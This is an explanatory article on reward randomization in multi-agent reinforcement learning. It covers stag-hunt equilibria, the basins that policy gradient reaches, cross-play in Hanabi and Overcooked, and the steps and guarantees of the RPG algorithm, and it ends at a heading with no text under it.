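# Reward randomization and the discovery of equilibria in multi-agent games

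## Games with more than one stable outcome

Reward randomization is a training method from multi-agent reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which several programs (agents) learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Many games have several stable outcomes, and agents that learn such a game tend to reach the same one in every run, often one that gives every agent a low reward. To address this, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, proposed training agents on versions of the game with altered payoffs, then returning them to the original game. Most of the game theory needed to explain why this should help can be illustrated by a game with two players and two actions each.

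### The stag hunt

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. A policy is a player's rule for choosing actions, and it can involve chance, as in "hunt the stag with probability 0.7". A best response is a policy that earns a player as much as possible given the other players' policies.

The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau. Hunters are silently tracking a stag when a hare runs past, and each must immediately decide whether to keep tracking the stag or grab the hare. In the two-player version, each player chooses Stag or Hare without seeing the other's choice. Each cell below lists the row player's payoff first. The payoffs are given in letters, then in the numbers from Tang and colleagues' example.

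| | Partner plays Stag | Partner plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | a, a = 4, 4 | c, b = −10, 3 |
| **Hare** | b, c = 3, −10 | d, d = 1, 1 |

A game is a stag hunt if its payoffs satisfy a > b ≥ d > c. A player does best when the two catch the stag together (a) and worst when waiting for it alone (c). Hunting a hare gives a payoff in between, b or d depending on what the partner does.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. If both players choose Stag, each earns 4. A player who switches to Hare gets only 3, so Stag-Stag is an equilibrium. If both choose Hare, each earns 1. A player who switches to Stag gets −10, so Hare-Hare is also an equilibrium. If one chooses Stag and the other Hare, the outcome is not an equilibrium, because the stag hunter gets −10 and would get 1 by switching to Hare. There is also an equilibrium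 in which both players randomize, choosing Stag with probability 11/12. It is unstable because a small shift in one player's odds gives the other a reason to always choose Stag or always choose Hare.

A game can have several stable outcomes when a player's best response depends on the partner's choice. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, contrasts this with the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. That game has a single equilibrium, which is bad for both players, but there is no uncertainty about which equilibrium they will reach.

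### The best outcome and the safest bet

Stag-Stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, which gives both players their highest payoff. Hare-Hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium, and Hare is the better choice for a player who is unsure what the other will do. If the partner is equally likely to play either, the average payoff is (4 − 10)/2 = −3 for Stag and (3 + 1)/2 = 2 for Hare. Stag is the better choice only when the partner's probability of playing Stag exceeds 11/12, or about 92%.

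The standard test, due to the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, takes what each player would lose by leaving an equilibrium while the other stays, and multiplies the two losses together. The equilibrium with the larger product is the safer one. The product is (4 − 3)² = 1 for Stag-Stag and (1 + 10)² = 121 for Hare-Hare, so Hare-Hare is safer by a wide margin. In Garrido-Merchán's milder stag hunt, where a lone stag hunter still gets 1 and a hare is always worth 3, the products are 1 and 4. If c in the table is raised from −10 to 0.5, they are 1 and 0.25, which makes Stag-Stag both the best outcome and the safer one. All of these games have both equilibria, but the amount of trust needed to choose stag depends on the payoffs.

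Doubt also reinforces itself when players learn from one another. *Prosocial Learning Agents Solve Generalized Stag Hunts Better than Selfish Ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2018) describes how a little doubt about the partner makes an agent play safe, which gives the partner less reason to hunt, and so on until they reach the poorer equilibrium.

### Conventions

Other games have several equilibria with the same payoffs. The philosopher David Lewis based his 1969 account of convention on such a game. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) gives its simplest form: two players each choose A or B, and both get 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. A and B might stand for driving on the left and driving on the right. Both-left and both-right are equilibria that differ only in their labels. They have the same payoff and risk, so neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance distinguishes between them.

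A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if the partner follows it too. It doesn't require explicit agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) includes David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke. Philosophers usually add that the alternatives are in some sense equally good, but machine learning researchers also use the term when one way of coordinating scores somewhat better than another.

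Players fail to coordinate for different reasons in the two kinds of game. Stag hunters can miss the outcome they all agree is best because they don't trust each other. Drivers who have learned to use different sides of the road can collide even if they trust each other completely.

### Games played over many steps

Most games that interest machine-learning researchers last many steps, and the usual model for them is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. At each step, the players choose actions at the same time, each receives a reward, and the game moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the players' actions. Each player tries to maximize its expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less. In many such games, a player sees only part of the state and must act on what it has observed so far.

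Peysakhovich and Lerer turned the stag hunt into a game of this sort, in which two agents move around a five-by-five grid containing two plants and a stag. A plant is worth 1 point to whoever steps on it. The stag is worth 5 points to each agent if both step on it together, but an agent that steps on it alone loses points. "Stag" and "Hare" are now whole policies, and playing "Stag" means approaching, waiting and moving in at the right moment. The definition of an equilibrium is the same, except that a player now considers switching to any other policy for the entire game. There are far too many policies to check every cell of a payoff table, so researchers let agents learn and see which policies they settle on.

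Even in a common-payoff game, where every player receives the same score, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, but poor ones can be too. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two players get 0 if both choose the first action, a large prize if both choose the second, and a penalty if they choose differently. Both choosing the first action is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone would get the penalty instead of 0. This is true however large the prize is, even though the players have no conflict of interest.

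### Policy gradient, self-play and cross-play

The most common way to learn such games is policy gradient, a training method that adjusts a policy's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, in the direction that raises expected reward. A neural network may have millions of parameters, but the stag hunt needs only one per player, the probability θ of playing Stag. Tang and colleagues describe training as a loop of two steps. First, the agents play each other, and each uses the results to estimate the gradient ∇, the rate at which its expected payoff changes as its own θ increases. Each then updates by the rule θ ← θ + α∇, where α is a small step size. If both agents start at θ = 0.5, Stag averages −3 and Hare averages 2, so the first update lowers both probabilities of playing Stag. The method uses only the local gradient and does not compare one equilibrium with another.

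In self-play, researchers train and score a policy with the same partner. This has worked very well in two-player competitive games such as chess and Go. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains why having several equilibria does little harm in these games. When one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, equilibria are interchangeable, so a player loses nothing by following its part of one equilibrium against an opponent who follows another. Cooperative games lack this property, so two policies that score highly together in self-play may score poorly with other partners.

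Cross-play tests whether policies from separate training runs work together by pairing them. Hu and colleagues (2020) used it in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* as an easier substitute for trials with human partners. Suppose two runs of the driving game both learn perfectly, but the first learns to drive on the left and the second on the right. The cross-play matrix lists the score of each policy paired with itself and with the other.

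| | Partner from run 1 (left) | Partner from run 2 (right) |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver from run 1 (left)** | 1 | 0 |
| **Driver from run 2 (right)** | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores and the other cells hold the cross-play scores. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) gives the usual summary, which is the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score. Here that gap is 1 − 0 = 1, the largest possible, although neither run made a mistake. In the stag hunt, a policy that learned Stag gets −10 when paired with one that learned Hare, which gets 3.

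Researchers want a small gap for zero-shot coordination, which means working well with an unseen partner from the first episode. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a setup in which the parties can agree in advance on a learning rule but not on the random seeds for their training runs, since a shared seed could lead them to a shared convention.

A large gap does not prove that conventions have clashed. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) point out that some runs may have learned badly, or learned policies that break down in unfamiliar situations. They built a toy game to show the second problem. One player sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb, and the second player must guess the animal. Whichever button the first player presses, whether the bulb's number is odd or even reveals the animal, so the players need no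 convention. Agents from separate runs still failed together, because each second player had learned to read only the bulbs that its own partner used.

### Hanabi and Overcooked

Two cooperative games supply much of the evidence on conventions. Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who hold their cards facing outwards, so that each sees everyone's hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours: in each colour three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Together the players try to build a stack in each colour, from 1 up to 5. On a turn a player does one of three things:

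- Give a hint, which costs one of the group's eight information tokens. A hint names a colour or a rank and points to all the cards in one other player's hand that match it.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card. If it does not come next in its colour's stack, the group loses one of three lives.

The group scores one point per card in the stacks, up to 25, and scores zero if it loses all three lives. (Much early research counted the cards played before the last life went, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.)

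Bard and colleagues calculate that players can give at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi, too few to tell everyone the colour and rank of the 25 cards they need to play. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. A beginner who hears "this card is red" will often guess that the card is playable, because there was little other reason to mention it. Learning agents can adopt codes that are much further from common sense. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) cites agents that used a hint of "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. Other colours could have served as well, and *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) notes that other positions in the hand could have too. Each code works between partners who share it, but a partner with a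 different code may play the wrong card and lose the group a life. Separately trained agents often fail together in this way.

In Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from a video game, both players see the whole kitchen. Two chefs on a small grid put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both players 20 points, and the aim is to serve as many as possible in the time allowed, which was 400 steps in the original experiments. At each step, a chef moves in one of four directions, stands still, or interacts with whatever is in front of it. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) has the chefs cook tomato soup instead, and *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) uses both the original game and a newer release with tomatoes and customizable orders.

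How much room there is for conventions depends on the kitchen layout, and Carroll and colleagues designed five. In Cramped Room the chefs mostly have to avoid bumping into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages each chef is better placed for some of the jobs. Forced Coordination splits the work so that neither chef can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit it is better to pass onions across a counter than to carry them round it. In Coordination Ring the chefs travel between opposite corners of a loop, and presumably do best if both go clockwise or both anticlockwise. Conventions can form about who fetches the onions, who brings the dish and where to hand things over.

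How much differing conventions affect play in Overcooked is less clear than the game's popularity as a test of coordination suggests. Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents separately on each layout. In Cramped Room the average score was 259 in self-play and 257 in cross-play, where agents from different runs are paired, so conventions could have made almost no difference. The score fell from 214 to 96 in Coordination Ring and from 163 to 59 in Counter Circuit. But when they started training episodes from a wider range of situations, still without training agents from different runs together, cross-play scores rose to 198 and 140. Much of the original gap therefore came from agents meeting situations they had never practised, and Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the layouts have few alternative conventions. Coordination Ring looks like the exception, since they suspect it has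 two equally good strategies. Even after the broader training, it had a gap of 71 points, the largest of the five layouts.

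## Why policy gradient keeps reaching the safe equilibrium

When two players start by choosing Stag half the time, the first policy-gradient update moves both towards Hare. The stag hunt is small enough that we can also work out where learning ends from every other starting point. The starting points that lead to a given equilibrium form its basin of attraction, and the size of the basin is the chance of reaching that equilibrium from a random start. Peysakhovich and Lerer had already linked the choice between Stag and Hare to these basins. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* that general convergence theorems guarantee policy gradient will reach a stable equilibrium if it starts close enough to one, but don't establish which equilibrium it reaches from other starting points.

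### The balance point

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two players' probabilities of playing Stag. Player 1's expected payoff is the sum of the four cells of the payoff table, each weighted by its probability:

U₁ = aθ₁θ₂ + cθ₁(1 − θ₂) + b(1 − θ₁)θ₂ + d(1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂)

Differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives player 1's gradient:

∂U₁/∂θ₁ = (a + d − b − c)θ₂ + c − d

Player 1's gradient depends only on the partner's probability of choosing Stag, θ₂, and not on player 1's own. With the standard payoffs (a = 4, b = 3, c = −10, d = 1), the gradient is 12θ₂ − 11. It is positive only when θ₂ is above 11/12, where Stag becomes the better choice. Player 2's gradient is the same with θ₁ in place of θ₂.

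Tang and colleagues describe the riskiness of the game by a single number ε, which satisfies a − b = ε(d − c). Here a − b is what a player gains by joining a partner who hunts the stag, and d − c is what a player loses by hunting it alone. Setting the gradient to zero gives the balance point

θ* = (d − c)/(a − b + d − c) = 1/(1 + ε)

In the standard game the gain is 1 and the loss is 11, so ε = 1/11 and θ* = 11/12. The gradient also gets stronger below this point than above it, reaching −11 against a partner who always plays Hare but only +1 against one who always plays Stag.

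### An upper bound on the chance of reaching Stag

If both players start below θ*, both gradients are negative, so both probabilities fall and the gradients become more negative. The pair therefore can't reach Stag-Stag unless at least one player starts above θ*.

If the two starting probabilities are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1, both fall below θ* with probability θ*². The chance of reaching Stag-Stag is then at most 1 − θ*². This is Theorem 1 of Tang and colleagues, which they state for ε between 0 and 1:

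P(Stag-Stag) ≤ (2ε + ε²)/(1 + 2ε + ε²)

For ε = 1/11, the bound is 1 − 121/144 = 23/144, or about 16%. When ε is small, the bound is close to 2ε, and Tang and colleagues conclude that restarting training from new random points requires a number of restarts at least proportional to 1/ε.

### The exact chance is much lower

Having one player above the balance point is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the players start at θ₁ = 0.95 and θ₂ = 0.5. Player 2's gradient is 12 × 0.95 − 11 = 0.4, so player 2 moves slowly towards Stag. Player 1's gradient is 12 × 0.5 − 11 = −5, so player 1 moves towards Hare more than twelve times as fast. After one update with step size 0.01, θ₁ is 0.90 and θ₂ is 0.504. Player 1 is now below 11/12, so both values then fall. This start is still one of the possible successes counted in Theorem 1.

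An exact answer comes from gradient flow, the idealized case in which players follow the true gradient in very small steps. Write k for a + d − b − c, which is 12 here. The two probabilities then change at the rates

dθ₁/dt = k(θ₂ − θ*) and dθ₂/dt = k(θ₁ − θ*)

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the difference between θ₁ and θ₂ shrinks over time. Adding them shows that the sum θ₁ + θ₂ moves away from 2θ*, and moves faster the further away it gets. Whether the sum rises or falls depends only on which side of 2θ* it started, so the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 2θ* divides the two basins.

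In the square of all possible starts, the Stag basin is the triangle between this line and the corner where both players always play Stag. Each of its short sides has length 2(1 − θ*), so for any θ* of at least 1/2 its area is

P(Stag-Stag) = 2(1 − θ*)²

With θ* = 11/12, the chance is 2/144 = 1/72, or about 1.4%, less than a tenth of the bound. If either player's starting probability of hunting the stag is below 5/6, the pair can't reach Stag-Stag, even if the other player starts out certain to hunt it.

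The ratio of the bound to the exact chance grows as the game gets riskier, because for small ε the bound is about 2ε and the exact chance is about 2ε². In the table, only c, the payoff for hunting the stag alone, varies, while a, b and d stay at their standard values. The last column is one divided by the exact chance.

| c | Balance point θ* | Bound from Theorem 1 | Exact chance under gradient flow | Average number of runs to reach Stag-Stag once |
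|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 6/7 | 26.5% | 4.1% | about 25 |
| −10 | 11/12 | 16.0% | 1.4% | 72 |
| −20 | 21/22 | 8.9% | 0.41% | 242 |
| −50 | 51/52 | 3.8% | 0.074% | 1,352 |
| −100 | 101/102 | 2.0% | 0.019% | 5,202 |

At c = −100, treating the bound as the true probability gives an estimate of about 51 runs, roughly a hundredth of the number actually needed. Tang and colleagues' estimate for restarts is also correct only as a minimum, since the number needed under gradient flow grows like 1/ε². Even in the standard game, a 95% chance of seeing Stag-Stag at least once takes 215 runs. That is feasible for a game with two parameters, but much less so when each run trains a pair of neural networks for hours. This is the practical reason to redraw the payoffs instead of the starting points, the subject of Tang and colleagues' second theorem.

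### Runs with a standard algorithm

Tang and colleagues also trained agents on the matrix game with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. They set c to −5, −20, −50 and −100, with ten random seeds for each value. They present the runs as an illustration of the theorem that policy gradient rarely finds Stag-Stag when the risk is high, but they don't state in the text how many runs succeeded.

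Ten seeds are enough to show that Stag-Stag is rare, but too few to measure how rare. If the seeds had been uniform random starts under gradient flow, the chance that at least one of the ten would reach Stag-Stag would have been about 34% at c = −5, 4% at c = −20, and below 1% at the two harsher settings. At c = −100, ten seeds can't distinguish the theorem's bound from the exact formula, because ten failures is the most likely result under both.

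Real training may also be less favourable than a uniform random start. A new policy network usually gives every action roughly the same probability, so both players begin near θ = 0.5, deep inside the Hare basin for every row of the table. Changing the seed moves the starting point only a little and seldom brings it near the dividing line. So 1/72 may be too high an estimate for the standard game, and restarting an ordinary network could succeed far less often than the formula predicts.

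### Why more exploration doesn't help

In the stag hunt, agents get stuck on the poorer solution even though they have seen the better one. The usual remedy, more exploration, means trying actions that currently look worse in case one turns out to be better, but these agents already try both actions. Two players who each choose at random catch the stag together in a quarter of all rounds and collect 4 each time. However, each player credits the result to its own action, and against a random partner Stag yields −10 as often as 4, for an average of −3, while Hare averages 2. Each player correctly concludes that Hare is better for now, and as it plays Hare more often, Hare's advantage grows for the other player.

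*Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) illustrates the same problem with two hunters who have cornered a dangerous animal. They succeed if they attack together, but a hunter who attacks alone is injured, and at first both act randomly. If the injury outweighs the prize, agents that can't represent the value of joint actions never learn to attack. Researchers call this relative overgeneralization. An agent judges an action by its average result over whatever its partner happens to be doing, so an action that works only when the partner responds in a particular way looks bad.

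A single player can't escape the safe equilibrium by exploring more, either. Once the partner has settled on Hare, each try at Stag earns 11 points less than Hare would. That stays true until the partner also switches to Stag, and the partner has no reason to switch first.

Exploration can even undo cooperation that a pair has already learned. If the partner has learned Stag but picks an action at random in one round out of five, it plays Hare 10% of the time. Stag then earns 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 on average, while Hare earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so the agent does better by switching to Hare.

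Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, proved a general version of this for another learning rule, smooth Q-learning. In their model, agents shift probability towards actions with above-average payoffs, while an exploration term pulls them back towards choosing at random. In a mild stag hunt (a = 3, b = 2, c = 0, d = 1.5), if either agent raises its exploration enough before reducing it to zero, both end up at Hare-Hare. This happens wherever they started, even close to Stag-Stag, and whatever exploration schedule the other agent follows.

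When exploration is heaviest, the learning process has only one resting point, close to random choice, and Hare earns a higher reward than Stag against a nearly random partner. As exploration fades, this resting point moves to Hare-Hare. A separate resting point reappears near Stag-Stag along the way, but the agents are no longer near it. Exploration of this kind favours the safe, or risk-dominant, equilibrium, which in the stag hunt is the worse one. In games where the risk-dominant equilibrium is also the best one, the same process leads agents to the best outcome.

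Experiments with many agents support the same conclusion, though less directly. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) trained 900 agents on a grid and found that cooperation collapsed as exploration increased. But their agents played a prisoner's dilemma instead of a stag hunt, and all shared one neural network. They attribute the collapse largely to this sharing, and the collapse was less severe when they divided the agents among ten networks.

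A different proposal is to make agents explore combinations of actions together. *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that uniform exploration of joint actions would lead agents to the best joint strategy more often. This makes most sense in long games, where two agents acting independently may almost never happen to carry out both halves of a plan. In the matrix game, independent random choice already covers all four combinations equally, so wider coverage alone would change nothing. The agents would also have to learn from the combination instead of averaging over the partner's actions. (Tang and colleagues report that in their larger games, too, standard policy gradient kept reaching a poor equilibrium even with strong exploration methods.)

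### Limits of the derivation

The figure of 1/72 depends on three simplifications: each player has two actions, the learner adjusts θ directly, and the learner knows the exact gradient.

Neural networks usually compute a score for each action and convert the scores into probabilities, rather than adjusting the probabilities directly, so probabilities near 0 or 1 change slowly. Replicator dynamics, a standard model from evolutionary game theory, also slow down near the extremes. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) calculates the basins exactly for these dynamics. In its stag hunt (a = 5, b = 4, c = 0, d = 2), the balance point is 2/3. The Stag basin has a curved boundary and covers 26.4% of the square, whereas the straight-line formula gives 2/9, or 22.2%. The same kind of calculation for the standard game gives about 2.1% instead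 of 1.4%, which is still small.

Direct measurement on a grid of starting points gives figures of this order for a game that isn't too harsh. Shcherbinin and colleagues ran ordinary policy gradient from 441 evenly spaced pairs of starting probabilities in a stag hunt, and 27.0% of them led to Stag-Stag. (A correction that takes the partner's own learning into account raised the share to 42.6%.)

The size of a basin can also depend on features of the learner unrelated to payoffs. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) analyses agents that learn the values of actions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Across all learning rates, the basin of the equilibrium it studies covers between 1/16 and 3/4 of the possible starting points. When agents explore little and give enough weight to later rewards, this basin can be larger if they update their estimates gradually than if they replace them outright.

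Real learners also estimate their gradients from a limited number of games, which adds noise. Noise can push a pair across the dividing line in either direction, but it matters mainly for pairs already close to the line. From θ = 0.5 in the standard game, the two probabilities would have to rise by more than 0.4 on average to cross the line, while the expected gradient steadily pushes them towards Hare.

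With more actions or many time steps, the starting points no longer form a square that can be divided. In the grid version of the stag hunt, untrained agents hardly ever complete the moves that catch the stag, so the chance of reaching the better equilibrium depends both on whether they discover those moves and on whether they trust each other to make them. The two-action formula accounts only for the problem of trust.

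## How reward randomization works

Restarting training gives the players a new starting point in the same game, but in a risky stag hunt nearly all starting points lead to Hare. Reward randomization changes the game itself, which moves the boundary between the basins. If c, the payoff for hunting the stag alone, rises from −10 to 0.5 while the other payoffs keep their standard values, the balance point falls from 11/12 to 1/3, and the chance of reaching Stag-Stag from a random start rises from 1.4% to 78%. Players who begin by choosing at random move towards Stag in the modified game. Once they have learned it, they can return to the original game, where Stag-Stag is still an equilibrium.

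Someone who knows that the lone hunter's penalty causes the problem can make this change by hand. In a larger game it is often unclear which payoff to change, so Tang and colleagues change payoffs at random and check afterwards which changes helped.

### The steps of the algorithm

The full algorithm is Reward-Randomized Policy Gradient (RPG). It has six steps:

1. Choose a reward space, the set of altered reward functions to search. The rules of the game stay the same, and only the value of what happens in it changes. If no reward function in the space makes a behaviour easy to learn, the later steps are unlikely to find it.
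2. Draw N reward functions at random from this space. If N is too small, every draw may favour the same behaviour.
3. Train a separate pair of policies on each altered game with ordinary policy gradient. An altered game can have several equilibria of its own, so this step can still end at a poor one. In one of Tang and colleagues' grid games, the same altered rewards led agents to hunt together with some random seeds and to wait in a corner with others.
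4. Score every pair in the original game and keep the best. In the stag hunt, total payoff is an obvious score because both players prefer the same equilibrium. Where their interests conflict, researchers have to choose an evaluation function, and a different choice may select a different pair.
5. Warm up the value function, a network that predicts how much reward will follow from each situation. Methods such as PPO make an action more likely if it turns out better than predicted. After training on altered rewards, the predictions are wrong for the original game, so RPG retrains them before it changes the policy. If the warm-up is too short, bad predictions can push the policy away from what it has just learned.
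6. Fine-tune the selected pair with policy gradient on the original game. This adapts the pair to the real payoffs, but it can also destroy the behaviour that the search found.

Step 3 takes most of the computation. For Agar.io, an online game in which players grow by absorbing smaller players, Tang and colleagues drew only four or five reward functions, depending on the version of the game. The randomization phase lasted 40 million steps. In the standard version, only the best pair then went through 3 million steps of warm-up and 17 million of fine-tuning.

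The ordinary policy gradient baseline trained for 60 million steps. That matches the training of the pair RPG selected but leaves out the steps used to train the pairs it discarded. The population baseline is a more even comparison because it trains as many ordinary policies as RPG does, from different seeds, and keeps the best.

### Rewards based on events

An unrestricted reward function for a long game would assign a number to every combination of state and actions. Monster-Hunt, for example, has two agents, one monster and two apples on a five-by-five grid. These can be arranged in up to 25⁵ ways, or about 9.8 million, and the agents have 16 combinations of moves in each arrangement. If this many rewards were chosen at random, they would mostly average out over an episode and give the agents little to learn from.

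Tang and colleagues change only how much each kind of event is worth. The reward to player i is

R_w(s, a₁, a₂; i) = φ(s, a₁, a₂; i) · w

Here, s is the state, a₁ and a₂ are the two players' actions, φ is a list of features recording which events happened to player i, and w is a list of weights, one per feature. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. Every weight lies between −Cmax and Cmax, where Cmax is a limit the researchers set.

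Monster-Hunt has three such events: catching the monster together, eating an apple, and meeting the monster alone. In the original game they are worth 5, 2 and −2 points. With Cmax set to 5, RPG might draw the weights (5, 0, 5), so that an agent gets as many points for meeting the monster alone as for catching it with a partner. Hunting then carries no risk, and apples are worth nothing, so they don't draw agents away from the monster. RPG searches over three weights instead of a table with more than 100 million entries.

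The limit Cmax mainly keeps rewards at a scale that the learning algorithm can handle. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect the equilibria. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every best response unchanged, so the weights of any linear reward function can be scaled down to fit within the limit without changing its equilibria.

Adding players usually doesn't enlarge the search, because the list of events stays the same. Tang and colleagues applied RPG unmodified to a three-agent Monster-Hunt. Hidden-utility self-play, a later method for training Overcooked partners, reuses this reward space.

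This simplification depends on someone knowing which events matter. In *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022) object that RPG requires a known reward function, and that a well-defined set of objectives may not be available in most settings. In a game that rewards only winning, φ would have a single entry, and changing its weight could only reward agents for winning or for losing. Researchers would have to invent intermediate events, and their choice of events would limit which strategies the search could favour.

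The weights also cannot distinguish between behaviours that produce the same events. In the driving game, the natural events to weight are matching and failing to match. Any positive weight on matching makes left and right equally attractive, so which one a pair learns depends on the random seed. Monster-Hunt has many such equilibria, in which both agents wait somewhere for the monster to come. Zhou and colleagues report that RPG found equilibria where the agents wait in a corner, but never any where they wait at an edge.

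A linear reward also can't make an apple valuable only after the monster is dead, unless that sequence is a separate feature. Because both players share the same w, the search leaves out games in which one player is generous and the other selfish.

### The guarantee for the stag hunt

In the matrix game, each cell of the payoff table is its own event, so w is (a, b, c, d). Tang and colleagues' Theorem 2 assumes that RPG draws the four payoffs independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, and that each player's initial probability of choosing Stag is uniformly random. Under these assumptions, the chance that no run has reached Stag-Stag after N draws is at most 0.6ᴺ.

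The result can be checked by sorting the altered games into four kinds, according to the signs of two payoff differences. By playing Stag instead of Hare, a player gains a − b if the partner plays Stag and c − d if the partner plays Hare. Each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the two are independent, so the four kinds are equally common.

| Altered game | Payoffs | Share of draws | Where the players end | Chance of this kind of game and Stag-Stag |
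|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag dominant | a > b, c > d | 1/4 | Both on Stag | 1/4 |
| Hare dominant | a < b, c < d | 1/4 | Both on Hare | 0 |
| Coordination | a > b, c < d | 1/4 | Both on Stag or both on Hare | 1/8 |
| Anti-coordination | a < b, c > d | 1/4 | On different actions | 0 |

In a coordination game, each player does best by matching the partner. Half of these runs end at Stag-Stag, because the random payoffs favour neither action, so a game with its balance point at θ* is as likely as one with its balance point at 1 − θ*. In an anti-coordination game, each player does best by doing the opposite of the partner, so one ends on Stag and the other on Hare.

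Adding up the last column gives a success rate of 3/8 per run. The chance that all N runs fail is therefore (5/8)ᴺ, or 0.625ᴺ, slightly worse than the theorem's 0.6ᴺ.

The difference arises because the proof assumes that a run can miss Stag-Stag only if at least one player's first gradient points towards Hare. Under the theorem's assumptions, this happens in about 59% of runs, so 0.6 is a correct upper bound on its probability. But in about another 8% of runs, the game is an anti-coordination game, and the players end on different actions even though both first gradients point towards Stag.

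Suppose a = 0.2, b = 0.6, c = 0.5 and d = −0.3, and the players start with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5 of playing Stag. Each player's gradient is 0.8 − 1.2θ, where θ is the partner's probability of playing Stag, so both first move towards Stag. Once the player who started at 0.5 passes 2/3, the other's gradient turns negative, and that player moves back towards Hare and ends there. The opposite happens in about 4.5% of runs, which are coordination games where one player first moves towards Hare but the pair still reaches Stag-Stag. Together these give 59 + 8 − 4.5 = 62.5%.

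The correction changes little in practice. Reward randomization takes 8/3 (about 2.7) draws on average to find Stag-Stag, and seven draws are enough to find it with a probability of at least 95%. Restarting takes 72 runs on average in the standard stag hunt, and thousands when the penalty for hunting alone is −100. The average for reward randomization does not depend on how risky the original game is, because RPG does not use the original payoffs until it scores the results.

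The 3/8 figure is also more robust than the chance of success from restarting. It holds for any range of payoffs, provided RPG draws all four independently from the same continuous distribution. It also holds for learners whose basins have curved boundaries, as long as the learning rule treats the two actions alike. And it holds when both players start close to 0.5, as new neural networks usually do, because in a random coordination game such starts are equally likely to lie on either side of the boundary.

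Small changes to the original payoffs would work much less well, because the draws have to be wide enough to change which action has the higher expected payoff against a player who chooses Stag half the time. If RPG moved each standard payoff by at most 1, the most favourable altered game would have a = 5, b = 2, c = −9 and d = 0. Its balance point is 3/4, so a random start would reach Stag-Stag with a probability of only 12.5%, and players starting at 0.5 would still end at Hare-Hare.

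### More actions and longer games

The guarantee is strong partly because the matrix game is small. It has four payoffs and four pure outcomes, meaning outcomes in which neither player randomizes. Training on random payoffs leads to Stag-Stag and Hare-Hare with probability 3/8 each, and to each of the two mismatched outcomes with probability 1/8. This is close to picking one of the four outcomes at random, which would find Stag-Stag with probability 1/4. A researcher could also skip the learning and be certain to find the best outcome by scoring all four in the original game.

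Searching with random payoff tables becomes less efficient as the number of actions grows. Suppose each player has m actions, every payoff is an independent draw, and the learner treats all actions alike. Every action is then equally likely to be the one both players settle on, so the chance that they both settle on a particular action is at most 1/m. Finding that action therefore takes at least m random tables on average. With two actions, the upper bound is 1/2 and the actual probability is 3/8.

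Time steps make the number of possibilities grow much faster. Even if each agent ignored its observations and followed a fixed plan, four possible moves at each of ten steps would give 4¹⁰ plans, about a million. Over the 50 steps of a Monster-Hunt episode, the number of plans has 31 digits. Assigning a separate random payoff to every combination of plans would amount to guessing the right plan.

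Event-based rewards avoid this growth because the number of weights does not depend on the length of the game, but Theorem 2 does not apply to them. For RPG to work with only a few draws, a sizeable fraction of weight vectors must make the wanted behaviour easy to learn, which depends on the game and the chosen events. It is plausible that enough of them do when the obstacle is a large penalty attached to one event, as in a stag hunt, since many draws will reduce the penalty or turn it into a reward.

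Changing the weights helps much less when agents rarely perform the rewarded behaviour. If untrained agents never trigger an event, they never receive its reward, whatever its weight. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) describes a related technique that adds random changes to the reward within a single training run. This helped PPO and another standard algorithm escape poor solutions, but the technique has similar difficulty when rewards are extremely sparse or tasks are extremely long.

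In practice, RPG can also draw weights more coarsely than the theory suggests. Tang and colleagues list only whole-number weights for Monster-Hunt, such as (5, 1, −5) and (4, 2, −2), and weights of 0, 0.5 or 1 for Agar.io. Coarse draws cover a small reward space quickly but can miss behaviours that agents learn only within a narrow range of weights.

### What fine-tuning keeps and what it erases

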